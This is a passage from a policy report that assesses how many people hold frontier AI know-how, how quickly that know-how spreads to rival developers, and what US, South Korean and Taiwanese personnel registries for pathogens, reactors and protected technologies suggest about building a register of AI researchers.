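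Hardly any of these people could train a frontier model. But Barnett found that many innovations take only a handful of chips to develop, so one of them could still discover a method that makes training much cheaper without ever having worked on a large run. The wide figures include too many people to serve as a count of those who can train frontier models, but they show how many people a ban on research might have to cover.

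### "Tens of thousands"

In his 2026 paper on verification, Scher calls tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate of the number of researchers relevant to frontier AI. He does not explain how he chose this figure. It falls between the earlier treaty's figures of 5,000 technical staff and 70,000 conference-goers, so it is best read as a judgement about those figures rather than a new count.

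Scher is also estimating something slightly different from Luan. He wants to know how many people an agreement would need to monitor, so his number should be larger. Officials would want to know about a talented deputy, an academic with an unusual new method or an engineer who left a frontier laboratory last year, even if none of them could currently lead a large training run.

His figure is small enough for governments to deal with researchers individually. If an interviewer saw two researchers a day for 220 working days a year, 68 interviewers could meet about 30,000 people annually. Preparation, translation and travel might require several times as many staff, but the agency would still be modest in size. Interviewing ten million people at the same rate would take almost 23,000 interviewers, and nearly all of those people would have nothing useful to tell them.

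The table gives the main estimates from the narrowest definition to the widest.

| Estimate | Who it covers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Under 150 | People Luan would trust to train a frontier model with a very large compute budget | His judgement, in a 2025 interview with Heath |
| Hundreds | People critical to frontier development | A common belief, according to Scher and colleagues, who cite Luan |
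| Under 1,000 | Luan's first group, plus about 500 valuable contributors | The same interview |
| 2,708 | People credited on six models from 2024 and 2025 | Contributor lists, added together |
| About 5,000 | Technical staff at top AI companies | The same lists, plus an allowance for companies that publish none |
| Tens of thousands | Researchers relevant to frontier development | Scher's judgement in 2026 |
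| About 70,000 | People who attend the top AI conferences | An estimate by Scher and colleagues, with no method given |
| About 1 million | All employees of the main AI hardware companies | Staff numbers at ten companies, rounded up from 896,000 |
| Millions to tens of millions | People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Website users, course students and software developers |

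## How fast the know-how spreads

A register of a few thousand people would be most useful if what they know mostly stayed with them. If other developers can learn the same methods within months, officials could track everyone on it and still see a growing number of laboratories become able to train frontier models.

The spread of know-how is hard to measure directly, so researchers instead measure how long other developers take to match a leading model and how much cheaper matching it becomes.

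### How long open models take to catch up

The diffusion lag is the time between a capability appearing at a leading laboratory and someone outside matching it. Most measurements compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, makes this comparison with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score (150 for GPT-5).

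*Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average* (Emberson, 2025) measures how much later the best open models reached a given score than the best closed models. From January 2023 to October 2025, the lag averaged 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. It varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but for a while in 2024 Meta's open Llama 3.1 was level with the best closed model.

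Epoch AI used a slightly different method for 2026. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) takes the best open model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May and finds the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months. The test is generous to open models because it counts one as level if it wins in at least 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark results. If the open model's central score has to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grows to six months.

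Kimi K2.6, an open model from Moonshot AI, illustrates the stricter test. It came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. The lag then grew daily until a better open model came out.

The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that diffusion has slowed, because four is well within the uncertainty of the earlier estimate.

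The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking skills. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* (July 2026), AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. It paired each open model with a closed model that did about equally well, then compared their release dates. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, performed like Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also ran longer tests on simulated networks. In one, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI's estimated lag of 4 to 7 months comes from these two results, and is down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

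GLM-5.2's lag behind closed models differs on almost every test. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, rated its overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated that it matched a closed model only 3.4 months older on an index from the company Artificial Analysis. But the best closed model on that index scored 60 to GLM-5.2's 51, so a follower can quickly match an older model and still be far behind the current leaders.

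AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match two large jumps in closed models' hacking ability in April 2026. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research, includes an October 2026 estimate that open models lag closed ones by 6 to 7 months in cyber skills. It also gives a lag of about seven months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs.

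The real lags may be longer than most of these figures, because developers of open models seem to tune them harder to public benchmarks than closed laboratories do. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a measured lag of four months would really be seven or eight. Closed laboratories also hold back some of their best models, which outsiders cannot include in an average.

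### A lag between models is not a lag between people

All these figures describe models. The lag in human know-how could be much shorter or much longer than the lag in model capability.

Developers who lack chips may learn a method long before they can show it. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Ho, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Ho notes that even if such companies understood a rival's new method on the day of release, they would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. That would account for most of a four-month lag.

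A company can also match another company's model without learning how its makers built it, by training on that model's answers. The company gains some of the model's ability but very little of the judgement that went into building it. Its engineers could be years behind the other company's even if its model is behind by only months.

More chips can also make up for less skill. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, and DeepSeek-V3.2, released that December, have almost the same score in Edwards and Emberson's data (147.4 and 146.5). Grok 4 took roughly 120 times as much compute to train, though the Grok 4 estimate is speculative. DeepSeek reached this level of capability five months later, but was probably much better at using chips efficiently.

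The lag between open and closed models is also an imperfect measure of how much know-how leaks out of laboratories, because it depends partly on which companies choose to publish their models. OpenAI and Google both release open models but keep their strongest ones closed. If either company opened its best model, the lag would shrink at once, even if no know-how had reached another company.

### The falling cost of catching up

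The compute that developers need to reach a fixed level of capability falls every year. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated that it had fallen about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023, counting only pre-training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with two similar estimates. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year, and a study of falling prices among open models found about threefold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a slightly higher estimate of fivefold a year.

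*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which MIRI published in December 2025, gives a much larger number. It picks a score on the Artificial Analysis index, which averages ten benchmarks, and finds the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. A straight line fitted to those models, with compute on a logarithmic scale, gives the yearly fall in the training compute needed for that score. The post repeats this for a dozen scores. The median fall is 16-fold per year, and an average with subjective weights is about 60-fold. The post's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

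The post's simplest check compares two models from Alibaba. The second came 7.5 months after the first and beat it with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to about a 40-fold reduction in compute per year.

The estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. The lower ones are mostly attempts to isolate how much the methods themselves have improved. The higher ones measure the least compute needed to do something that somebody has already done. A follower knows that the goal is possible, can read what the leader published, and can often train on the leader's outputs. Training on those outputs can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's ability for 3% of the compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

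The first model to reach a score may also have used more compute than it needed. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach 45 on the index, in February 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with roughly a tenth of the compute, a difference too large to come from a week's progress in training efficiency. One commenter argued that most of the result came from Grok 3 and Llama 3.1, which both used a lot of compute for what they could do. With both models excluded, the weighted average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the commenter withdrew the claim.

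The yearly fall ranges from a factor of 2 at one score to a factor of 30,000 at another, and some trend lines are based on only two models. Newer models also do more of their computation while answering, so part of the cost has moved from training to use.

Epoch AI's best guess is that AI software improves tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, but it calls the evidence shoddy. It also notes that one of the best-known methods for estimating this rate assumes every laboratory has equally good software at any given date. Without that assumption, progress might be as much as nine times slower than the method suggests. Because of the assumption, the method also cannot be used to measure differences in software between laboratories, which are what a register would help to protect.

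A rough calculation can test the estimates against the observed lag. A company with a tenth of the leader's compute would need about two years to make up the difference at a rate of 3 times a year, ten months at 16 times a year, and a little under seven months at 60 times a year. Companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute have recently trailed by four to seven months, which fits the higher rates better.

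These rates would matter a lot under a halt. Under MIRI's draft treaty, an unmonitored training run could match the largest permitted one after 4.2 years if training methods improved threefold a year, after about 20 months if they improved 16-fold, and after less than 14 months if they improved 60-fold. The two shorter estimates are probably too pessimistic, because the high rates come from a period when leading laboratories kept releasing new models and thousands of people were free to copy them. A halt would stop much of that, though the open models already released would remain available.

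### Cheap discoveries and expensive tests

Catching up takes less computing power than leading, but finding new methods can also take little. Barnett found in July 2025 that eight H100s were more than enough to develop around half the innovations he studied. Scher puts the corresponding total at around 10²¹ operations, which eight H100s running at 40% of their top speed would complete in under four days.

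*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach and colleagues (2025), seems to support the opposite conclusion. In its experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM with 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times as efficient with thirty times as many. If the trend continued to 10²³ operations, all the improvements studied would together increase efficiency more than 20,000 times. Most of that gain would come from the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

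Both findings can be true. Barnett counted innovations, while Gundlach and colleagues measured how much gain each one brought, and half the innovations could easily bring much less than half the gain. A method that brings a modest gain on eight chips might also bring the largest gain on a hundred thousand.

However, the transformer was already clearly better in tiny experiments. The Google researchers who introduced it trained their larger published model in three and a half days on eight chips much slower than the H100. Gundlach and colleagues ran all their experiments below 10¹⁸ operations and used the trend to estimate the gain at scales 100,000 times larger. A small team could make the same kind of forecast, but it would be taking a bigger risk than a company that could afford the full test.

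So a large compute budget may help researchers more in judging which ideas to trust than in coming up with them. Ho notes that AI laboratories spend most of their compute on experiments, and that modern language models, the rules for scaling them up, and reasoning models all came from OpenAI or Google, which had plenty of compute. This suggests that chip controls would slow discovery even where they could not prevent it. They would be least effective against people who already knew from experience which small-scale results tend to hold up, and these are the people a register would aim to include.

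### Six ways a method reaches a rival

Know-how can spread through at least six channels. A register records people, so it would miss any know-how that spreads without a listed researcher moving or talking.

| Channel | What the rival gets | What a register might show |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Methods, usually without the data or the failed attempts | Nothing |
| Open weights | A finished model and its internal design | Nothing |
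| Training on a rival's outputs | Some of the model's abilities | Nothing |
| Staff moves and gossip | Judgement, habits and knowledge of what failed | The move, but not the gossip |
| Theft | Files, code or weights | Perhaps who had access |
| Independent discovery | The method itself | Only people who are already listed |

These channels are hard to separate in practice. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several other companies produced their own within months. DeepSeek's version, R1, may have taken a tenth of the compute, though the figure for o1 is a guess. OpenAI had published little about how o1 worked, so some of the followers may have found the method themselves, and others may have pieced it together from hints. A register cannot hide the news that something works. Ho compares the effect of such news to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory shows that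 something is possible, others are willing to spend heavily on it.

Academics have done the same with less money. When Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small university team came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited public information.

Open weights spread the finished model more than the skill of making it. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter about Chinese technology, notes that companies that release weights usually withhold the training data, the data-preparation pipelines and the training code. But another developer can build on the model without these. According to unnamed people in AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, other Chinese laboratories start from DeepSeek's open base model and close the remaining gap with further training. The evidence is thin, but this practice would explain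 how several companies keep up without each mastering large-scale pre-training.

The evidence on training with a rival's outputs is better. When DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on answers from its own R1, the model scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, against 79.8% for R1. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained the same way scored 28.9%. Developers can use this technique with about 4 billion tokens. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using it on Claude, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens. Ho guesses that the technique cuts the compute a follower needs several times over, but doubts that it makes up for a tenfold shortage. It also doesn't transfer all the know-how, because models with strong reasoning usually need reinforcement learning of their own. A laboratory could prevent much of this copying by limiting its best models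 to internal use or selected customers.

### How much passes through people

Ho lists gossip and staff moves among the ways that know-how spreads, but does not quantify either. Engineers have left OpenAI for Mistral AI, a smaller French company, but many people move the other way, especially from universities to rich companies. Higher pay probably draws skilled people to the leading companies. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The current flow of people may therefore help the leading companies at least as much as it helps their followers. A halt could reverse that flow, because it would abolish the best-paid jobs.

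Followers still have to work some things out for themselves. MiniMax and Zhipu, for example, spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. They could skip most of those experiments if papers, downloads and new recruits supplied everything they needed. Some of the missing knowledge is probably tacit, though some may apply only to their own chips and data.

Trade-secret suits give some evidence of how know-how spreads when employees change jobs. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI. The next month it sued OpenAI itself, claiming that OpenAI was hiring xAI's staff to get xAI's secrets, which OpenAI denied. These are one competitor's allegations against another, so they are weak evidence of how much leaked. But xAI apparently thought a few departing employees could do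 it serious harm.

Lawsuits are a poor way to count leaks. A company usually sues when it has found a suspicious download, but an engineer who remembers which experiments failed doesn't need to download anything. The law also lets her use most of what she remembers, so many of the most valuable transfers never reach a court. Some companies also sue mainly to frighten other employees who might leave.

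An employee can steal secrets without changing jobs. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI data centres. He had copied the files while he worked at Google and was secretly involved with technology companies in China. A register that recorded only his official employer would have shown nothing unusual.

### When money and open papers were not enough

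Some rich companies have struggled to join the leaders even though they could buy chips and read the literature, which is evidence that know-how spreads less easily than the shortest lags suggest. In Emberson's data, Grok 3 took about ten times as much training compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the two scored about the same. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, scored 133.5, while OpenAI's o3, released the same month, scored 144.2. Meta used far less compute on Maverick than xAI used on Grok 3, so a lack of skill may not be the whole explanation. But Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, could have paid for a bigger run, and by then developers had published a great deal about training.

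Meta then hired many researchers, offering some of them enormous sums. Ho wrote on 7 April 2026 that it was too early to see the results. The next day Meta released Muse Spark, which scored 155.1 on the index, less than three points below the best closed model in Edwards and Emberson's data. A year earlier, Meta had been more than ten points behind.

This is probably the best evidence in these measurements that researchers have know-how that is missing from their papers. But it comes from one company, and Meta was also buying chips on a huge scale, so nobody can say how much of the recovery came from the new staff. The case also shows how quickly a rich employer can acquire such a team if nothing stops the researchers from moving.

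If leading laboratories publish less and restrict who can use their models, followers will have to rely more on hiring people who already know the methods. Alibaba has moved towards closed releases, and Meta offered Muse Spark only through its own service, though it planned to publish open versions eventually. The Chinese government has proposed export licences for the most capable models. But companies have changed their minds before, as Baidu did when it gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success.

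## Registers and personal licences in other fields

Several governments already list or license named people because of what they handle or know. The United States does this for people who work with dangerous pathogens or operate nuclear reactors. South Korea and Taiwan have newer rules for people who work on protected technologies such as advanced chips. Nobody designed these systems for AI researchers, but they show how hard it is to keep such a list accurate and how much trouble being listed causes people.

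In each system, officials can decide who belongs on the list by checking something outside a person's mind. In the pathogen programme, they check who has access to the pathogen, so they don't have to judge who knows enough about anthrax to be dangerous.

### People who can reach a pathogen

In autumn 2001 someone sent anthrax through the US mail, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The following year Congress passed a law to control access to "select agents", which are listed pathogens and toxins such as anthrax, the Ebola virus and ricin. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) regulates those that threaten people, and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, regulates those that threaten animals and crops.

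Laboratories have to register, and everyone in them with access to a select agent needs a security risk assessment. According to *Security Risk Assessments*, the programme's FAQ, access includes the ability to get hold of an agent. A technician with a key to the freezer would therefore need approval even if she never opened it.

The assessment is an FBI background check and does not test scientific skill. Applicants submit two sets of fingerprints and answer questions about their criminal record, immigration status, drug use and mental health. FBI staff check the answers against government databases, and CDC or APHIS makes the final decision. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005) lists eleven grounds for refusal, such as a conviction for a crime that carries more than a year in prison, or reasonable suspicion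 of involvement with terrorists. Because the grounds are specific, officials have little room to refuse someone they merely distrust.

Very few applicants fail the FBI's check. By the end of 2004 the FBI had completed 12,982 applications and found 72 people ineligible. In 2024 it found 18 ineligible, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. Seven of them were in the country unlawfully, and none had links to terrorism. The low number of refusals could mean that the check discourages unsuitable people from applying or that there are very few such people, and the figures can't show which.

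At the end of 2024 the programme had 8,902 approved people at 230 registered organisations. One country therefore already keeps a list of nearly twice as many people as the 5,000 technical staff that Scher and colleagues estimate work at top AI companies. Approval lasts three years. Laboratories add and remove their own staff in a national database. Inspectors made 196 visits in 2024.

Setting up the list was harder than running it. Applications were due on 11 April 2003, but by then the FBI had received only 11% of those it would receive by November. About 41% of the total had missing information or unusable fingerprints. Less than two weeks before the final deadline, the FBI replaced 18 temporary staff with nine permanent ones, which cut its capacity from about 1,200 checks a month to 500. At the deadline, 3,855 applications were still pending, and regulators had to give provisional access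 to people who had applied properly. The FBI cleared the backlog by June 2004. From then until the inspection, it usually finished a check within 45 days.

These laboratories had a strong reason to cooperate, because their staff could not legally work without approval. Former AI researchers would have much less reason to send in their forms.

The Department of Defense also asked the FBI to exempt 400 of its people who already held security clearances. The FBI and other agencies refused because the law allowed no such exception. The inspectors also found that the assessment included databases that the usual checks for a Top Secret clearance did not. A government setting up a researcher register should probably expect similar requests from AI companies that vet their own staff.

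CDC and APHIS also opened a new record each time someone applied again because they had changed their job or name. By March 2004 the FBI had found more than 1,300 duplicates. AI researchers change jobs often, so a register of them would need to give each person one permanent number from the start.

### What the auditors found

The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Controls Over Select Agents* (2021) examined ten of the 34 organisations then registered with APHIS. At one, a person's clearance expired on 12 January 2020, and the government did not renew it until 12 March. The database listed that person as cleared throughout the lapse. APHIS officials described a daily check for lapses but could not show that anyone had kept the log. They emailed the laboratory on 5 March, almost two months after the clearance expired.

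One lapse across ten organisations is a low number, but the auditors did not choose the ten at random, so it can't be used to estimate a national error rate. APHIS has since described a better system, in which approval ends automatically at midnight on the expiry date and the laboratory gets warnings 90, 45 and 7 days beforehand.

The records of the pathogens themselves were worse. One organisation's files listed 15 strains that were missing from the national database, while the database listed 23 that were missing from the files. The auditors wanted officials to review the database regularly. APHIS replied that this would not help, because only a physical inspection could establish what a laboratory held.

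APHIS had a point, and it shows how useful it is for a register to list physical things. When two lists of strains disagree, an inspector can look in the freezer, but there would be nothing physical to inspect if two lists of AI experts disagreed about whether someone knew how to train a frontier model.

People on the programme's list must hand over private medical and criminal information, wait several weeks for approval, and risk up to five years in prison if they break the rules. A scientist can leave the list by giving up her access, and the laboratory will then remove her name. After that, the programme does not track where she works, although she still knows how to grow anthrax.

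### Reactor operators

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) individually licenses the people who operate American reactors, and candidates have to pass an exam to get a licence.

Excelsior's *How to Obtain a Senior Reactor Operator License* (2022), a presentation from an American university, describes the training for a senior licence. Candidates spend 520 hours on shift, supervised by licensed operators, and also train in a classroom and a simulator. The written exam has 100 multiple-choice questions and takes about six hours. Candidates also run a simulated reactor through two scenarios in a crew of three and show that they can carry out tasks around the plant.

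After passing the exam, a reactor operator must keep in practice, retrain and take further exams regularly, see a doctor every two years and take part in drug and alcohol testing. According to the NRC's *Operator Licensing*, the licence is valid only at the facility where she trained. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Expiration*, it ends after six years, or sooner if she leaves her employer or the employer decides she no longer needs it.

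A reactor operator who moves to another plant has to qualify again, whereas a doctor can take her licence to another hospital. This suits the NRC because an operator who has left the control room cannot damage the reactor, so there is no need to follow her. The NRC also has few places to watch, with 94 commercial reactors at 56 sites by its own count. With five rotating crews of three at each reactor, the industry would need about 1,400 licensed operators. The true figure is probably higher because some licence holders supervise or teach.

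Plants draft about nine in ten of the exams, although the NRC reviews every draft and its own examiners run the operating tests. In the 2016 financial year, about 95% of applicants for an ordinary licence and 94% of applicants for a senior licence passed. The rates may be high simply because plants wait until people are ready. In the same year, NRC inspectors checked retraining at about 45% of reactors and reported nine problems, some with the quality or security of exams.

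An AI regulator would need even more help from industry, because the skills change quickly and the leading companies publish little about them. A test might well be out of date within a year.

A more basic problem with exams is that the NRC tests reactor operators because incompetent ones are dangerous, whereas a halt agreement would be concerned with the most competent engineers. If a high score put someone on a researcher register, anyone who wanted to stay off it could fail on purpose. Exams would make more sense in a system that let frontier development continue under supervision, where a company might have to put a licensed engineer in charge of each large training run.

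### South Korea's designated specialists

In South Korea, employers propose the names. The *Act on Special Measures for Strengthening the Competitiveness* (2022) protects "strategic technologies", which officials choose for their importance to security and the economy. The Korean law firm Shin & Kim notes that the government updates the list of these technologies every year and that it covers fields such as chips, displays, batteries and robotics. Under the act, a strategic technology is automatically also a "national core technology", an older category with its own protection law. But Shin & Kim caution that the two categories serve different purposes and that neither simply contains the other.

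A company that holds a strategic technology can ask the industry minister to designate particular jobs and people as specialised. A committee chaired by the prime minister considers the request before the minister decides. Article 14, which governs these designations, requires no exam or background check. It leaves the procedure to a presidential decree, and sets no renewal period and no limit on the number of specialists.

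The company may then sign a contract with the specialist that bars her from moving to a foreign firm in the same business for an agreed period. The contract may also require her to report her next job. The restriction has state backing but is still contractual, and Article 14 sets no penalty for a specialist who refuses to sign and no maximum length for the ban.

In South Korea, the engineer can travel without asking permission, but her employer can request her immigration records if she consents or if there is "serious concern" that the technology will leak abroad. The justice ministry must supply the records unless it has a compelling reason not to. Her employer could therefore learn that she had left the country, which is close to the tracking of "whereabouts" that was removed from MIRI's draft treaty. Article 14 does not define "serious concern", so a worried company might stretch it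 to cover an ordinary holiday.

In return, the government has to prepare measures that support specialists' long careers and work within the country, and it can pay part of the cost. Neither American system described here offers anything similar. If the support is generous, some engineers may want to be on the list, which would make the list easier to maintain.

However, a company's interests only partly match the state's. It has good reason to nominate people foreign rivals want to hire, and less reason to nominate someone with dangerous knowledge whom nobody else is trying to hire. It could also use a designation to keep an underpaid engineer from leaving. The committee may catch some of this, but its members will usually know less about the engineer than her employer does.

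### Taiwan's travel approvals

Taiwan requires some people who work on "national core key technologies" to get permission before they visit mainland China. Its legislature added the requirement in 2022 by amending the Act Governing Relations between the People of the Taiwan Area and the Mainland Area, the main law on dealings with China. The rule covers people whose work the government has commissioned, subsidised or invested in above a set threshold. A committee of officials from several agencies decides on each trip.

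The requirement normally continues for three years after a person leaves the work, and someone who travels without approval faces a fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million (roughly $60,000 to $300,000). The government's first list, published in December 2023, covers 22 technologies, including the manufacture of chips at 14 nanometres or below.

This is a form of exit approval, but it is narrower than China's controls on its own AI staff because it covers only one destination. An engineer who wanted to meet a mainland employer could do so in Singapore. The rule can't stop a determined person from passing on what she knows, but it probably makes recruitment slower and more awkward, and it gives officials a warning when somebody applies to travel.

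The funding threshold keeps the list short and easy to administer, since the agency that pays for a project can ask for the names of everyone on it. But the threshold has little to do with risk, because two engineers could know the same chip-making process equally well and only the one with the government grant would need permission to travel.

### What each list depends on

| | Pathogens (US) | Reactors (US) | South Korea | Taiwan |
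|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | A listed material | A facility | A job and a contract | A state-funded project |
| How a person qualifies | FBI background check | Training and exams | Employer's request and minister's decision | Work on a listed technology with enough public money |
| Who decides | CDC or APHIS | NRC | Industry minister | Committee of several agencies, for each trip |
| When it ends | After three years, unless renewed, or when access ends | After six years, unless renewed, or when the job ends | Contract sets the length of the job ban | Normally three years after the work ends |
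| Main burden | Disclosure of private records | Long training, regular tests | Limits on foreign jobs, possible release of travel records | Permission for mainland travel |

The American lists are easier to keep accurate because they cover only people with current access to a place or a material. Laboratories and power plants track who enters, and they can lose their right to operate if they admit someone who isn't authorized. The Asian rules cover people after they leave a job, when they are most likely to take knowledge to a rival, but officials must rely on contracts, border records and the honesty of the people covered.

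### Possible anchors for frontier AI

A large chip cluster is the closest AI equivalent of a nuclear reactor. It is expensive and uses a great deal of power, and its owner already has to control who can start a training run. A regulator could require the owner to keep a list of those people and check it against the cluster's logs. This would work best in a country that still allowed frontier training, because the people on the list would have a legitimate reason to use the cluster.

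Unlike a reactor operator, an engineer can use a cluster from another country or under a colleague's account. If a halt made it unlawful to train frontier models, nobody would need access to a cluster for that purpose, and a list based on access would soon be empty, even though the engineers would still have their knowledge.

Access to model weights looks more like access to a pathogen. A company stores the weights of its best model in a few protected places and can record who is able to copy them. Such a list would help prevent theft but would be a poor guide to who can train the next model. Someone who runs a chatbot service might need the weights every day without knowing much about pre-training, while a specialist in preparing data might never use them. Developers have also publicly released the weights of many strong models.

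Inventory counts are also less likely to reveal the theft of model weights than the theft of vials. In 2024 laboratories reported nine losses of select agents. One laboratory later recovered the missing material, and the other eight cases were due to record-keeping, but the counts had at least shown that something was wrong. If someone copies a set of weights, the original is still there and the count still balances. The contrast is imperfect, since a thief could grow more bacteria from a small sample, but she would still need to take the sample.

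Employers would probably be the most practical starting point. They know who worked on which part of a model in much more detail than published contributor lists show, and officials could check their information against payroll records. Companies could nominate people, as they do in the Korean system, which might keep the list short. But Korean companies nominate specialists to protect their own secrets. An AI company that expected a halt to end its main business, and hoped to restart one day, might prefer to leave its best people off the list, and a new company set up to evade the rules would nominate nobody.

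A register tied to public funding would miss most of the leading laboratories in the United States, which are private companies. It would work well only if governments moved frontier work into a joint public project like the proposed MAGIC, because the project's staff list would then include everyone permitted to do that work.

### Skill without the material

All these anchors rest on the assumption that a person needs something rare to do harm, which is only partly true of AI. Training a frontier model takes an enormous cluster, but Barnett's findings suggest that eight chips are enough to develop many of the methods behind one. Hardly anyone has a good reason to keep Ebola virus, so a list of those who do is short and informative, but eight AI chips have so many ordinary uses that a list of everyone with access to them would be long and uninformative.

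The pathogen programme does have a procedure for material found in unexpected places. A hospital laboratory that finds a select agent in a patient's blood, for example, must notify the government. If the laboratory is not registered, it must also register, destroy the sample or send it to a registered laboratory. The programme received 1,484 such reports in 2024. Unregistered laboratories made 23% of the reports to CDC and 44% of those to APHIS. This suggests that people outside a register will report a discovery when reporting is routine and easy.

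MIRI's draft treaty would give a similar channel to engineers who accidentally discovered a restricted method. A hospital's case can end when it destroys its sample, but an engineer who deletes her code still remembers the idea. Officials might therefore want to keep in touch with her for years, even if she never worked with a large cluster again.

A register meant to track who has know-how would therefore have to list people for their past work. The UN Security Council did this for Iraq in 2002, when it demanded the names of former as well as current weapons staff. None of the criteria used in the American systems would keep people on a list after they have left the work, and the Korean and Taiwanese rules cover them only for a limited time or under a contract they have signed.

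## How a register could be defined and kept current

Officials could use at least six tests to decide who belongs on a register of people with know-how. Each test would include some people who could not help train a frontier model and miss some who could.

| Entry test | Wrongly includes | Misses | How to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer and role | Technical staff who never work on training | Academics, founders of new companies, people who left earlier | Describe the job as something else |
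| Authorship of technical reports | Executives and minor contributors | Staff of companies that publish no names | Leave the name off |
| Access to weights or training code | People who run or protect finished models | Former staff, anyone working from public code | Share an account |
| Command of a large compute budget | Weather forecasters, biologists, managers | Inventors who need only a few chips | Rent chips in small amounts |
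| Examination | Able people with no interest in frontier work | Specialists whose skill is not on the paper | Fail on purpose |
| Self-declaration | Cautious people who sign up just in case | Anyone with something to hide | Keep quiet |

### Jobs and author lists

A test based on employer and role could not rely on job titles, because several leading laboratories call nearly all their engineers and researchers "member of technical staff". Officials would do better to ask each company who has worked on any of a short list of tasks, such as pre-training, reinforcement learning and choosing training data. A company could try to hide an engineer by claiming that she worked on its products, but officials might be able to detect this from her salary.

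Officials can use the author lists on published papers without the company's help. In February 2025, researchers at the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford University, profiled 211 of the 223 people credited on five DeepSeek papers, mostly from an open catalogue of research. The profiles included where they had worked, with records going back to 1989. Johnston and Zegart updated the study in *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026) and identified 80 contributors with some American affiliation. A small team of academics can therefore produce a fair first draft of a register for an overseas company.

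A register based on author lists would depend on whom companies choose to credit. Google's paper on Gemini 2.5 lists 3,295 authors, while OpenAI lists 260 for o1 and 417 for GPT-4o, according to *Google hides secret message in name list of 3,295 AI researchers*. Google arranged some of the names to spell out the message as a joke, so their order doesn't show who contributed most.

Registering only the "core" contributors would not solve this. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, counted 85 core contributors out of 287 for GPT-4, 222 out of 529 for Llama 3 and 712 out of 1,254 for an earlier Gemini model. The same rule would therefore register 30% of the contributors to GPT-4 and 57% of those to Gemini. Even the totals are uncertain, since Scher and colleagues counted 559 authors on the Llama 3 paper. Companies could also stop publishing contributors'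 names if authorship put people on a government list.

### Code, chips and exams

Access to training code is probably a better sign of skill than access to weights, because people who run a finished chatbot also need the weights. Code repositories usually record who changed each line, so inspectors could see what an engineer did as well as what she was allowed to open. Inspectors would need to copy those records on the first day of a halt, before anyone deleted them. A secret project could avoid these records by starting with a fresh copy of the code somewhere else.

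A register based on compute could use the threshold in the MIRI draft treaty, which would monitor any cluster of more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in mid-2025). Registering everyone in charge of such a cluster would cover most people preparing a large training run, but it would miss many people who invent new algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the hardware used to develop 36 innovations in pre-training. It estimates that the machine used to develop the transformer had less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100.

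How officials measure compute also matters. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. One was ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's training among many chips. Its inventors used hardware equal to about 50 H100s but ran it only briefly, so a limit on cluster size would have caught them, while a limit on total operations would not.

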